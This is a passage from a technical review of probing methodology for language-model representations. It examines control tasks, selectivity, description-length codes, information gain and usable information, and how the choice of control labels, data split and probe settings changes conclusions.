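Voita and Titov wanted a measure that would make the search for settings unnecessary. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the representations, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. If the two share a probe that gives the correct label of example $i$ a probability of $p(y_i \mid x_i)$, sending all $n$ labels costs

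$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

bits. A label to which the probe gives a probability of one half costs one bit, and one with a probability of one eighth costs three. But Bob does not have Alice's trained probe, so the message also has to convey the probe in some form. The total is the *description length*, or codelength, and it combines how well the probe predicts with how complicated it is. Voita and Titov measure it in two ways.

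The **variational code** includes the weights in the message. Alice and Bob agree beforehand on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, and training finds a distribution $\beta$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim \beta} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

The KL divergence measures how far $\beta$ departs from the prior, and is the number of bits needed to send the weights $\theta$. The rest is the average number of bits needed to send the labels. Voita and Titov chose a prior under which training tends to remove units that save fewer bits than they take to send.

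With the **online code**, Alice sends Bob only the labels, never the probe's weights. She sends the first 0.1% of the labels without a probe, which takes about 5.5 bits per label for 45 tags. She and Bob then train identical probes on those labels, and she uses hers to send the next 0.1% in fewer bits. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and continue with larger and larger blocks. The total number of bits is small if a probe can learn the task from few examples.

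Voita and Titov tested both codes on the default MLP-2, using the first layer of ELMo. The probe's accuracy was 97.5% on the real tags and 91.9% on the control tags, but the variational codelengths were 85 and 470 kilobits. Training with the variational code also produced a small probe for the real task without a separate search over sizes. It reduced the two hidden layers from 1,000 units each to 55 and 35 for the real tags, but only to 272 and 260 for the control tags.

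Across the ten MLPs, the variational codelength stayed between 82 and 85 kilobits for real tags but ranged from 468 to 648 kilobits for control tags, with the smallest probes producing the longest control codes. The control codes were between about 5.5 and 7.9 times as long as the real ones. Voita and Titov's claim of stability therefore holds well for the real task and for the order of the two tasks, but not for the size of the gap between them, which is the closest equivalent of selectivity.

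Description length also leaves some choices to the researcher. In *Pareto Probing*, Pimentel and colleagues point out that the result depends on the prior, and that one could "hack" it to favour particular probes. In *Conditional probing*, Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) add that one still has to choose a family of probes to optimise over.

In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) question whether description length is necessary. Voita and Titov argued for it partly because ordinary probes often score almost as well on an untrained language model as on a trained one. Ray Choudhury and Kalra examined 17 probing datasets and found that many test items also occur in the training data. When they removed the items that a probe could answer by memorising, ordinary accuracy distinguished trained models from untrained ones on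 most datasets. For Penn Treebank tagging, a linear probe then scored 83.3% on BERT and 24.8% on an untrained copy.

Even without these items, the choice of probe mattered. On the same filtered data, an MLP scored 84.3% on the trained model, one point more than the smaller probe, and 48.8% on the untrained model, 24 points more. The gap between the two models therefore depended on the probe, and a researcher would still have to decide which probe's result to trust.

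Ray Choudhury and Kalra also argue theoretically that, for simple probes and large datasets, the codelength of the probe is approximately $\frac{p}{2}\log n$, where $p$ is the number of parameters and $n$ the number of examples. This does not depend on the representation, so they doubt that codelength is inherently better for comparing representations. But the formula covers only the probe, and the codelength of the labels still depends on the representation. The formula also fits Voita and Titov's probes badly. Their MLP-1 with 50 hidden units has 53,545 parameters and was trained on 950,028 words. The formula gives about 530 kilobits for this probe, whereas the whole variational code, including the labels, took 82 kilobits. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say they do not intend a general criticism of description-length probes.

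### How Hewitt and Liang chose their settings

Hewitt and Liang picked their settings by hand, without using any of these rules. They write that they wanted to encourage both accuracy and selectivity, but they don't say how they weighed one against the other. They reported the results on the same development set they had used to decide when to stop training.

Their choices for dependency edges are hard to reconcile with any sensible rule. For the bilinear probe, they chose weight decay (91.0% accuracy, selectivity 7.9) over dropout (90.4%, 16.7), giving up 8.8 points of selectivity to keep 0.6 points of accuracy. For MLP-1, they also chose weight decay (90.5%, 6.2) over dropout (93.8%, 0.7), but this time they gave up 3.3 points of accuracy to gain 5.5 points of selectivity. In a weighted sum, the bilinear choice requires a $\lambda$ below 0.07 and the MLP-1 choice requires one above 0.37.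 No single tolerance fits both choices. An accuracy floor between 90.4% and 90.5% would fit both, but nobody would set one there in advance.

The most likely explanation is that Hewitt and Liang excluded dropout from the candidates so that they could compare their chosen settings with it and with the defaults. But their claim that the right choice of probe gave considerably higher selectivity than dropout in all cases is wrong for the bilinear probe.

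The paper is also unclear about which settings they chose. For the MLP-2 on dependency edges, the body of the paper gives a weight decay of 0.1, while the caption to the results gives 50 hidden units. The caption is probably right, since another passage also recommends 50 units for this task. If the paper had stated a rule for choosing settings, readers could have worked out the choice themselves.

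### Comparing the layers of ELMo

The choice between accuracy and selectivity can also change a conclusion about the language model. Several earlier studies had found that probes tag parts of speech more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang used default probes to compare the two layers with each other and with an untrained network that reads the same word vectors as ELMo. The table gives accuracy and selectivity for each.

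| Task and probe | Untrained network | ELMo layer 1 | ELMo layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tagging, linear | 96.3 / 20.6 | 97.2 / 26.0 | 96.6 / 31.4 |
| Tagging, MLP-1 | 97.1 / 1.6 | 97.3 / 4.5 | 97.0 / 8.8 |
| Edges, bilinear | 79.9 / −4.3 | 89.7 / 6.7 | 84.5 / 6.2 |
| Edges, MLP-1 | 86.5 / −9.0 | 92.5 / −1.0 | 89.5 / 1.4 |

A linear probe for tagging is 0.6 points more accurate on layer 1 than on layer 2, but 5.4 points less selective. The bilinear probe is an exception to Hewitt and Liang's claim that layer 2 is more selective with every probe on both tasks.

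The reversal comes entirely from the control task. Moving from layer 1 to layer 2 lowers the linear probe's accuracy by 0.6 points on real tags and by 6.0 on control tags. Since the probe's design is the same in both cases, the fall in control accuracy suggests that word identity is harder to read from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang propose that probes do better on layer 1 because they can recognise the word more easily, rather than because the layer represents parts of speech better. The blog post *Designing and Interpreting Probes* adds that the result does not confirm this explanation and "merely reopens the question".

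Later work mostly favours layer 1. With all ten MLPs, Voita and Titov found a shorter code for real tags on layer 1 (82 to 85 kilobits) than on layer 2 (99 to 103). But a probe may need fewer bits on layer 1 for the same reason that it is more accurate there, which is that the word is easier to recognise.

Hewitt and colleagues addressed this directly in 2021 with *conditional probing*. They gave the probe ELMo's context-free vector for the word, $B$, alongside the layer's own vector, $\phi$, and compared it with a probe that received $B$ and a row of zeros:

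$$\text{performance}([B;\phi]) - \text{performance}([B;0])$$

Both probes can recognise the word from $B$, so the comparison measures only what a layer adds. Hewitt and colleagues measured performance by cross-entropy, using linear probes and a different collection of text. When they subtracted the score of a probe on $B$ from the score of a probe on each layer, layer 1 provided 0.20 bits of information about fine-grained part-of-speech tags and layer 2 provided 0.16. With conditional probing, the figures were 0.21 and 0.20. Layer 1 was still very slightly ahead, so layer 2's higher selectivity did not mean that it encoded parts of speech better. But Hewitt and Liang were right to suspect that most of layer 1's advantage came from word identity.

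## What a difference in selectivity between two settings means

If a researcher changes a probe's hidden size and its selectivity rises, the rise must come from the probes, because the representation has not changed. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020) express this exactly in an equation. They derived it to defend control tasks, but it also gives a reason not to choose whichever setting has the highest selectivity.

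### Information and misfit

Suppose that for one particular vector, the correct tag is noun three times in four and verb the rest of the time. The uncertainty about the tag is its *entropy*:

$$-(0.75 \log_2 0.75 + 0.25 \log_2 0.25) \approx 0.81 \text{ bits}$$

A probe that gives each tag a probability of one half has a *cross-entropy* of 1 bit here. The extra 0.19 bits come from the probe's probabilities $q$ being wrong. This excess is the *KL divergence* between the true probabilities $p$ and the probe's:

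$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_t p(t) \log_2 \frac{p(t)}{q(t)}$$

It is zero if the probe's probabilities are exactly right and positive otherwise. Its average over all vectors is the probe's *misfit*, $M$. A probe's cross-entropy is therefore the initial uncertainty about the tag $T$, minus the mutual information $I(T;R)$ between the tag and the representation $R$, plus the misfit:

$$H_q(T \mid R) = H(T) - I(T;R) + M_{\text{real}}$$

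Zhu and Rudzicz point out that cross-entropy can be low either because the representation is informative or because the misfit is low, which they interpret as the probe having learned the task. They conclude that Hewitt and Liang were right to distinguish the two, though Pimentel and colleagues had called this a false dichotomy.

The match is only approximate, though. Zero misfit means the probe extracts everything the representation contains about the tag. A probe can lower its misfit by memorising which words are nouns or by reading a grammatical feature, and the equation does not distinguish between the two.

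The same equation holds for the control probe, with the random label $C$ in place of the tag. Subtracting one from the other gives

$$H_q(C \mid R) - H_q(T \mid R) = I(T;R) + \big[H(C) - H(T) - I(C;R)\big] + M_{\text{control}} - M_{\text{real}}$$

The left-hand side is selectivity in bits. The control term comes first because a lower cross-entropy is better. Zhu and Rudzicz treat the bracket as a constant, so selectivity equals the information in the representation, plus a constant, plus the control probe's misfit, minus the real probe's misfit.

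### What cancels between two settings

Now compare two settings, $a$ and $b$, on the same representation with the same control labels. The information term and the bracket are the same for both, so they cancel:

$$S_a - S_b = (M_{\text{control},a} - M_{\text{control},b}) - (M_{\text{real},a} - M_{\text{real},b})$$

Any difference in selectivity between two settings is a difference in misfit. This follows directly from Zhu and Rudzicz's equation, though they do not draw the conclusion. One setting can have higher selectivity because it fits the real tags better or because it fits the control labels worse.

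In an invented example, the tags have an entropy of 3.6 bits and the representation contains 3.4 bits of information about them, so no probe can have a cross-entropy below 0.2 bits.

| Bits per word | Wide probe | Narrow probe |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy on real tags | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Misfit on real tags | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| Cross-entropy on control labels | 0.50 | 1.30 |
| Selectivity | 0.25 | 1.00 |

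The narrow probe fits the control labels 0.80 bits worse than the other probe and the real tags only 0.05 bits worse, so its selectivity is 0.75 bits higher. If the representation had contained only 1.4 bits about the tags and the misfits had stayed the same, the narrow probe's selectivity would have been −1.00 bits and the other probe's −1.75 bits, which is still a difference of 0.75 bits.

More data would not change the 0.75 bits, because misfit is an average over all text of the relevant kind. Sampling error can also inflate the winner's score, but fresh data does correct that.

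Zhu and Rudzicz recommend control tasks for choosing probes that better approximate $I(T;R)$, but their equation does not support this. They say a good probe should minimise its misfit on the real task. For a fixed representation, that is the probe with the lowest cross-entropy on the real task, which is the one Pimentel and colleagues recommend choosing. Adding the control probe's cross-entropy introduces a second misfit, which does not affect how well the first probe estimates the information. Zhu and Rudzicz also note that selectivity is a good estimate when the two misfits are similar, but maximising selectivity favours settings whose control misfit exceeds their real misfit by as much as possible.

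Changing the layer is a partial exception, because it changes the representation, so the information terms need not cancel. But if Pimentel and colleagues are right that one could in principle recover the sentence from its vectors, every contextual layer contains the same information about the tag, and layers differ only in how easily a probe can extract it.

### Control labels are not independent of the representation

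Zhu and Rudzicz's derivation assumes that the control labels are independent of the representation, so that $I(C;R)$ is zero. This is true before the labels are drawn. Afterwards, every token of a word has the same label, so anything that identifies the word also identifies its label.

If the labels were independent, no probe could do better than always guessing the most common one. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran a part-of-speech control task on GPT-2, a 2019 language model. The most common label accounted for 6.58% of the words, but a linear probe scored 48.75% and an MLP scored 69.58%.

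At the other extreme, suppose the vectors identify their words perfectly. Then $I(C;R)$ equals $H(C)$, and the control probe's cross-entropy is all misfit. Selectivity in bits becomes

$$M_{\text{control}} - H_q(T \mid R)$$

This is no longer an estimate of the information in the representation, even with a constant added. But the comparison between settings is unaffected, because $I(C;R)$ is the same at every setting. In the invented example, the control misfits are 0.50 and 1.30 bits with perfect identification, a difference of 0.80 bits. If the vectors instead left 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the control label, the misfits would be 0.20 and 1.00 bits, and the difference would still be 0.80 bits.

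### From cross-entropy to accuracy

Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity by accuracy, which does not split into information and KL divergence but can be split in much the same way. For any representation, each task has a highest accuracy that a classifier could reach, and every probe falls short of it by some amount. When two settings are compared on the same representation, the highest accuracies cancel and only the difference in shortfalls remains.

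When Hewitt and Liang cut their MLP-1 tagging probe to 10 hidden units, its accuracy fell on both the tagging task and the control task, so the whole gain in selectivity came from the drop in control-task accuracy.

Accuracy and cross-entropy can also rank probes differently. *Cosine Misleads* (2026) trained linear probes to predict the answers to 191 four-choice questions from the internal states of several versions of a vision-language model. On one version, the probe was 66.0% accurate with a cross-entropy of 1.307 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). On another, accuracy was slightly worse, at 64.9%, but cross-entropy was lower, and so better, at 1.122 nats. The first probe's cross-entropy was worse than the 1.267 nats from always predicting the overall frequencies of the four answers. These probes were trained on different models, but two settings on one representation could differ in the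 same way.

Control tasks are especially prone to this because of words that never occurred in training. Suppose 5% of the evaluation words are new, and an overconfident control probe assigns their correct labels a probability of one in a thousand. The loss on each of these words is about 10 bits, which adds 0.5 bits to the average cross-entropy. A probe that predicts the overall label frequencies for new words might add only 0.18 bits. Both probes get nearly all the new words wrong, so their accuracies barely differ, but the overconfident one appears more selective when selectivity is measured in bits.

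### Control functions and information gain

Pimentel and colleagues proposed a different control. Instead of replacing the labels, they keep the real tags and remove information from the representation. They call the operation that does this a *control function*, $\mathbf{c}$. Theirs takes a word's vector in context, identifies the word and returns a vector that is the same in every context, such as the word's FastText vector. The *information gain* is what the original representation adds:

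$$\text{gain} = I(T;R) - I(T;\mathbf{c}(R))$$

Training one probe on each kind of vector and subtracting the cross-entropies gives an estimate of the gain. For English tagging, the best probe on FastText had a cross-entropy of 0.39 bits and the best on multilingual BERT had 0.23, so the estimated gain is 0.16 bits. If FastText is replaced with learned vectors that initially encode only the word's identity, the estimated gain is 0.41 bits.

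Misfit also affects this estimate, which equals the true gain plus the FastText probe's misfit minus the BERT probe's. The true gain cannot be negative, because processing a vector cannot add information to it. Yet the estimate with FastText was negative in six of the eleven languages that Pimentel and colleagues tested, and was lowest in Turkish, at −0.13 bits. The BERT probe's misfit in Turkish must therefore have exceeded the FastText probe's by at least 0.13 bits, which is almost as large as the whole estimated gain in English. The difference was this large even though Pimentel and colleagues had kept the best of 50 probes for each estimate.

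Zhu and Rudzicz argue that selectivity measured in bits is equivalent to information gain, because the errors of the two measures differ only by terms that do not matter. Belinkov's review repeats the conclusion, calling the two criteria "almost equivalent, both theoretically and empirically".

The theoretical half of this rests on two assumptions. The first is that the control probe's predictions do not depend on the representation, which is false of any control probe that has memorised words. The second is that the control function removes everything the representation contains about the tag. But Pimentel and colleagues' control functions keep the word's identity, which is very informative about the tag. In English, the FastText vectors reduce uncertainty about the tag from 3.61 bits to 0.39.

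In one case in *Probing via Prompting*, controlling the labels and controlling the representation lead to opposite conclusions. The paper tested a linear probe, an MLP and a method that trains a prefix of 200 artificial tokens to make GPT-2 itself output the tag. It used an untrained copy of GPT-2 as the control on the representation.

| Method | Accuracy on trained GPT-2 (%) | Selectivity (points) | Advantage over untrained GPT-2 (points) |
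|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.28 | 19.80 | 81.14 |
| MLP | 94.01 | 24.43 | 46.12 |
| Linear | 89.56 | 40.81 | 50.72 |

Prompting ranks last by selectivity but first by its advantage over the untrained model. This counts against Zhu and Rudzicz's broader conclusion that researchers can control either the labels or the representation, as long as they randomise properly. It does not refute the equivalence for Pimentel and colleagues' control function, which is not an untrained network.

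### The sweep of 10,000 configurations

Zhu and Rudzicz tested the equivalence in their sweep of tagging probes on multilingual BERT. They varied the number of layers and hidden units, the weight decay, the maximum number of training steps and the learning rate, which took six values. They averaged each configuration's results over four random seeds, but drew the random control labels only once, before all the experiments.

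Zhu and Rudzicz calculated Spearman correlations to compare how selectivity and information gain rank the configurations. Selectivity is the usual difference in accuracy, and information gain is the difference in cross-entropy. A correlation of 1 means that the rankings are identical, and unrelated rankings have a correlation of about 0. For comparison, they also correlated the accuracy version of each criterion with its cross-entropy version.

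| Language | Selectivity with information gain | Selectivity: accuracy with cross-entropy | Information gain: accuracy with cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.18 |
| French | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.13 |
| Spanish | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.13 |

In this sweep, selectivity and information gain agreed about as well as accuracy and cross-entropy did, and neither pair agreed much. Zhu and Rudzicz conclude that selectivity and information gain "highly agree" because their correlations match those between accuracy and cross-entropy, which they call "two very strong baselines", but a baseline of 0.06 is not strong.

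A correlation of 0.16 over thousands of configurations is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is of little use for choosing a probe. If the joint distribution of the scores is roughly bell-shaped, the two criteria would rank two random configurations in the same order about 55% of the time in English and 53% in French, compared with 50% by chance.

The controls may contribute little even to this weak agreement. A probe scores higher on both criteria when it does well on the real tags, so the two rankings would tend to correlate even if control tasks and control functions had nothing in common.

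The derivation applies to selectivity and information gain when both are measured in bits. Zhu and Rudzicz recorded both quantities but did not report the correlation between them. A high correlation would have supported the theory and suggested that the low correlations come from mixing accuracy with cross-entropy.

Their plots do offer some support. For each probe size and weight decay, they kept only the learning rate with the highest accuracy, and the two criteria then ranked the sizes similarly. Perhaps the criteria agree on large differences between well-trained probes, while the full sweep contains many configurations that are poorly trained or nearly tied. The published correlations are not enough to tell whether this explanation is right.

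### Usable information

The argument from misfit treats misfit as an error in measuring how much information a representation contains, but many researchers want to know how *easily* a probe can extract that information. If a narrow probe can easily extract tags but not arbitrary labels, that is a fact about the representation, and misfit is evidence of it.

In their work on conditional probing, Hewitt and colleagues conclude that estimating mutual information is not the goal of probing. They note that a representation that gave every sentence a unique number would have the same mutual information with any property as BERT does, though it would be far less useful.

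Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, offer a replacement. It starts from a *predictive family* $\mathcal{V}$, which is the set of functions that someone may use to turn an input into probabilities, such as all linear probes. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest cross-entropy that functions in this family can reach:

$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[R](T)\big]$$

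Usable information, or *V-information*, is the improvement over the best prediction that the family can make without seeing the input:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(T) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(T \mid R)$$

The family must include functions that ignore the input, so usable information is never negative. If the family contains every possible function, usable information is the same as mutual information. With a restricted family, processing can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which has the same mutual information with its topic as the plain text but almost no usable information for an ordinary language-processing system. Decrypting the message makes the information usable. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that a representation can contain a great deal of information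 about a property in a highly nonlinear form, of which a linear predictor can use very little.

This gives selectivity a clear meaning. Suppose the real and control probes are each the best in the same family, and the family can output any fixed set of probabilities. Selectivity in bits is then

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to T) - I_{\mathcal{V}}(R \to C) + H(C) - H(T)$$

Apart from a constant, selectivity is the usable information about tags minus the usable information about random word labels. In the invented example, the narrow probe's selectivity of 1.00 would mean that a probe of that size can extract tags much more easily than random labels.

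Each hidden size defines a different family, so selectivity measures something different at each size. The wide probe's 0.25 is as correct as the narrow probe's 1.00, and a researcher can't tell from either number which family they ought to care about.

Hewitt and colleagues say that researchers should choose the family for "theory-external reasons", and they treat the family as a hypothesis about how the representation encodes the property. For example, they cite earlier work proposing that grammar is encoded geometrically, with squared distances between linearly transformed word vectors reproducing a sentence's syntax tree. They do not recommend a particular family.

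A probe's rank, its number of hidden units and any fixed limit on the size of its weights define the family it belongs to. Xu and colleagues use such a weight limit in one of their examples. The learning rate and the number of training steps only affect how close training comes to the best probe in the family. Usable information describes that best probe, which may not be the one in use. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) illustrates this with two systems that have the same one bit of usable information, although one makes no errors and the other is wrong half the time. If stopping early raises selectivity because the control probe is only half-trained, the increase is not evidence of what the family can extract.

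Weight decay falls in between. It penalises large weights without capping them, so a probe may learn larger weights when memorising random labels than when tagging. The real and control probes can then have different effective limits even though their settings are identical. A fixed limit on the weights would avoid this.

Xu and colleagues also give a reason to prefer small families that is unrelated to selectivity. They prove an upper limit on the error in estimating usable information from a finite sample. The limit is lower for families that are worse at fitting random noise, and for typical families it is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples.

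For selectivity to measure ease of extraction, researchers have to name the probe family before they see any scores, including any limits on rank, hidden units or weights, and give a reason for it that does not depend on the results. For example, someone who wants to know what a model's next layer could read directly might choose linear probes, because that layer starts by applying linear maps to its input. Researchers also have to state beforehand whether they will measure accuracy or cross-entropy, and how they will decide that both probes have finished training. Their conclusion should name the family too. Selectivity can support the claim that "a linear probe of rank 10 can extract parts of speech far more easily than arbitrary word labels". A researcher with no reason to prefer one family can still report the selectivity of several, but the highest of them has no special status.

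## What the control probe is given: labels, data split and settings

A researcher who has named the probe family in advance still has to decide which labels the control probe will learn, whether its test words may also occur in training, and whether it gets the same settings as the real probe. Each decision can change selectivity considerably, even when the representation stays the same.

### Matching the labels to the shortcut

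Giving each word type a random tag tests how well a probe can memorise words, but in some tasks the likely shortcut is something else. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) studied the internal states of two language models while the models wrote out their reasoning step by step. They copied each state into a second run, in which the model had to answer the same question immediately, and recorded whether the answer was correct. They then used a linear probe to predict this outcome from the state alone. States from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often than later ones, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position.

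They trained two kinds of control probe to measure this:

- The **origin control** gives each position in the reasoning one random label. For example, all states at position 40 might count as successes and all those at position 41 as failures.
- The **within-position control** keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the states at each position. If 30% of the states at position 40 were successes, 30% still are, but they now belong to random questions.

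The table gives AUROC averaged over 25 reasoning tasks, where 0.5 is chance.

| Model | Real probe | Origin control | Selectivity (origin) | Within-position control | Selectivity (within-position) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.615 | 0.221 | 0.552 | 0.284 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.796 | 0.599 | 0.197 | 0.532 | 0.263 |

The real probes are the same in both comparisons, but their selectivity is 0.06 to 0.07 higher with the within-position control. The origin control measures how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels for positions. The within-position control measures how high a probe can score from the real success rates at each position, which is a more direct test of the shortcut. Those rates evidently do little to raise a probe's score on most tasks.

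The origin control is not always stricter. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, LLaMA's selectivity is 0.219 with the origin control and 0.199 with the within-position control. The choice of control can also change the sign of the selectivity. On a task about judging causes, Qwen's selectivity is 0.042 with the within-position control but −0.021 with the origin control. Mehrafarin and Konstas report that within-position selectivity is positive for all 50 of their main probes, which is not true of origin selectivity.

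One could build a similar control for part-of-speech tagging by shuffling the real tags among the tokens of each word type. "Back" would be a noun and a verb as often as before, but its tag would no longer depend on the context. A control probe could then do no better than give each word its most frequent tag, which scores about 92%. A probe with 97% accuracy on the unshuffled tags could therefore have a selectivity of only 5 points, which would measure how much it gains from anything other than the word's identity. The rank-10 linear probe's selectivity of 33 points with random tags instead shows that it is bad at memorising arbitrary tags.

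Wang and colleagues made this kind of comparison without training a control probe. They probed Pythia-410M for whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. Always guessing the more common answer gives 66.9% accuracy, and a rule that uses only the last word before the verb gives 84.7%. Their probe reached about 93%, so the last word alone cannot account for the remaining eight points.

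### Control accuracy depends on the representation too

*Probing via Prompting* raises a more general doubt about random labels. Its method, which prompts GPT-2 with a trained prefix, scored 74.48% on the control task, higher than the linear and MLP probes. This surprised the researchers, because the same method had learned almost nothing about real tags from an untrained copy of GPT-2.

They thought control tasks assume that representations cannot encode random labels, and that control accuracy therefore comes from the probe alone. If this assumption holds, a probe should do equally well on the control task whichever model's representations it is given. They questioned the assumption and tested it by repeating the control task on the untrained copy.

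| Method | Control accuracy, trained GPT-2 (%) | Control accuracy, untrained GPT-2 (%) | Selectivity, untrained GPT-2 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 74.48 | 7.66 | 5.48 |
| MLP | 69.58 | 45.71 | 2.18 |
| Linear | 48.75 | 35.76 | 3.08 |

Control accuracy fell for all three methods because a probe can apply a memorised tag only if it recognises the word, which is easier with the trained model. This therefore affects comparisons between layers or models more than comparisons between settings on a single layer.

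Prompting is an extreme case because GPT-2 in effect becomes part of the probe. The prompt repeats the word after the sentence, and all 12 layers of GPT-2 process it together with the trained prefix. This may explain why prompting memorises well with the trained model but badly with the untrained one.

The two ordinary probes also had different inputs, with the linear probe using only GPT-2's last layer and the MLP using a weighted mixture of all 12. This difference may partly explain the linear probe's higher selectivity on the trained model.

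The results on the untrained model also show that the frequencies of the control labels matter. Prompting has the highest selectivity on this model, although it learned the least. The most common real tag covers 12.58% of the words and the most common control tag only 6.58%, so a probe that always guessed the most common tag would have a selectivity of 6.00 points. Hewitt and Liang drew control tags in proportion to how often each tag occurs in the real data, which on average removes most of this advantage.

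### Testing on familiar or new words

If a test word never occurred in training, a control probe can predict its label only from how common each label is. *Steerable but Not Decodable* used only such test words, and some of its conclusions depend heavily on this choice.

The paper tests whether the states of six language models contain the answers to 12 simple word tasks, such as naming a country's capital or an object's colour. At every second layer, an MLP probe predicts the first token of the answer from the model's whole vocabulary. The prediction counts as correct if the right token is among the probe's ten highest-scoring ones. Each of the 1,272 combinations of model, task and layer has a real probe and a control probe, and all the probes have the same settings. The paper counts the answer as decodable if, at the layer where the real probe scores highest, top-ten accuracy is at least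 0.10 and selectivity is at least 0.05.

Each task has between 60 and 95 inputs, each appearing in eight differently worded prompts. The training set contains 80% of the inputs, and the test set contains the rest, in all eight wordings. The paper attributes this design to Hewitt and Liang, but they split their data by sentence, so most of their test words also occurred in training. The paper also says its control measures the probe's raw capacity, including memorisation. The control cannot do that when all the test inputs are new, though it can still detect a probe that scores well just by learning which answers are common.

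#### The object-colour result

The paper reports that the control prevented six false positives, one per model, on the object-colour task. The real probes had high top-ten accuracy, but the control probes scored at least as high. The last column gives the selectivity that a perfect real probe would have had.

| Model | Real probe | Control probe | Selectivity | Selectivity of a perfect probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
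| Llama, base | 0.824 | 0.882 | −0.059 | 0.118 |
| Llama, instruct | 0.882 | 0.956 | −0.074 | 0.044 |
| Gemma, base | 0.882 | 0.963 | −0.081 | 0.037 |
| Gemma, instruct | 0.882 | 0.934 | −0.052 | 0.066 |
| Mistral, base | 0.868 | 0.941 | −0.074 | 0.059 |
| Mistral, instruct | 0.882 | 0.985 | −0.103 | 0.015 |

The task has only about eight colours, so a probe can include all of them in its top ten without using any information about the object. The control therefore correctly rules out high top-ten accuracy as evidence. But the paper also concludes that no decoder it tried could recover the colours from the models' states. The results do not support this, because in three of the six models even a perfect probe would have fallen short of the 0.05 threshold.

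There is also some evidence that the colours are present. The paper used the *logit lens*, which applies a model's own output layer to its intermediate states and needs no training. In the base Gemma model, this put the right colour in the top ten of about 256,000 tokens for 72.9% of objects. The paper counts five cases as invisible to every decoder, and three of them are object-colour cases. Top-one accuracy would have been a better test, because listing every colour can put the right one in the top ten.

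The negative selectivities may come from how the control labels were assigned. The paper describes them both as a shuffle of the real labels and as a uniform random draw from the set of labels. A shuffle would keep rare colours rare, but a uniform draw makes all the colours about equally common, so each one almost certainly appears in the control probe's training data. The real probe's test set, however, may include colours that are missing from its training data.

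#### Few test inputs and answers that do not recur

The test sets are also very small. The object-colour task has 85 objects, 17 of them in the test set. A real score of 0.882 means 15 of the 17 were right in all eight wordings, and the selectivity of −0.059 in the base Llama model is equivalent to a difference of one object. Even the largest task has only 19 test inputs, so getting one more right in every wording raises accuracy by 0.053. A single input can therefore lift selectivity from zero to above the threshold, and each model has 16 or 21 layers to choose from.

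Splitting by input causes another problem when each input has its own answer. If France is in the test set, "Paris" may never be a correct answer in training, in which case the probe learns only to give that token a low score. In the base Gemma model, the logit lens found the right capital for 93.3% of countries, while the best MLP probe found none. Because the logit lens succeeded, the paper does not conclude that the model fails to encode capitals. But the same problem may explain the synonym-naming task, one of the paper's five "invisible" cases.

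The design works better when several inputs share an answer and there are too many answers to fit in the top ten. One task was to name a word's category, such as "animal" for "dog". In the instruction-tuned Gemma model, the real probe scored 0.941 on new words and the control probe scored 0.169. The real probe could not have memorised the test words, and guessing common answers alone would not have produced such a high score.

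#### When a control score can fall below zero

With new test words, control accuracy stays near chance, so subtracting it hardly affects the order of the settings. This is not true of scores that have no lower limit. Wang and colleagues used such a score for their five *n-gram* tasks, which involve statistics about single tokens and short sequences of tokens. The probes had to predict numbers, and their score was

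$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{squared error of the probe}}{\text{squared error of always guessing the average}}$$

A perfect probe has an $R^2$ of 1, and one that always guesses the average has an $R^2$ of 0. Now suppose a control probe has fitted random numbers in training and makes predictions for sequences it has never seen. On average these predictions are right, but otherwise they have nothing to do with the targets. If the targets have variance $\sigma^2$ and the predictions have variance $v$, the squared errors add up:

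$$R^2_{\text{control}} = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2 + v}{\sigma^2} = -\frac{v}{\sigma^2}$$

Subtracting this negative number makes selectivity higher than the real probe's score. This happened on all five n-gram tasks, and on some of them selectivity exceeded 1. The hardest task was to predict how much the token two places back helps to predict the current one. On that task, the real probes on Pythia-410M had a median $R^2$ of 0.05 in the later stages of training. If the variance of the control's predictions were a tenth of the targets' variance, a probe with that score would have a selectivity of 0.15, three times its real score.

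Choosing settings by this kind of selectivity could favour over-parameterised probes. A more flexible probe fits the random training numbers more closely, so its predictions on new sequences vary more and its control score falls further below zero. This overfitting raises its selectivity. Counting negative control scores as zero would remove this advantage. Wang and colleagues did not choose settings this way, so their results do not show how often doing so would favour over-parameterised probes.

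Wang and colleagues' seven classification tasks used test words that the control probes had seen in training, so these probes could score well. Selectivity was negative for dependency distance and for a word's depth, which is the number of steps from the word to the top of the sentence's syntax tree. The researchers advise caution in interpreting these two tasks, although selectivity rose steadily on both. A ranking of all 12 properties by selectivity would partly reflect how the data were split.

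### Whether the control should reuse the real probe's settings

The control probe can reuse the real probe's settings, or the researcher can search for the settings that suit the control probe best. An invented example shows how much this choice can matter. All the probes in it have the same number of hidden units, and only the weight decay varies.

| Weight decay | Accuracy on real tags (%) | Accuracy on control tags (%) | Difference (points) |
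|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 96.0 | 78.0 | 18.0 |
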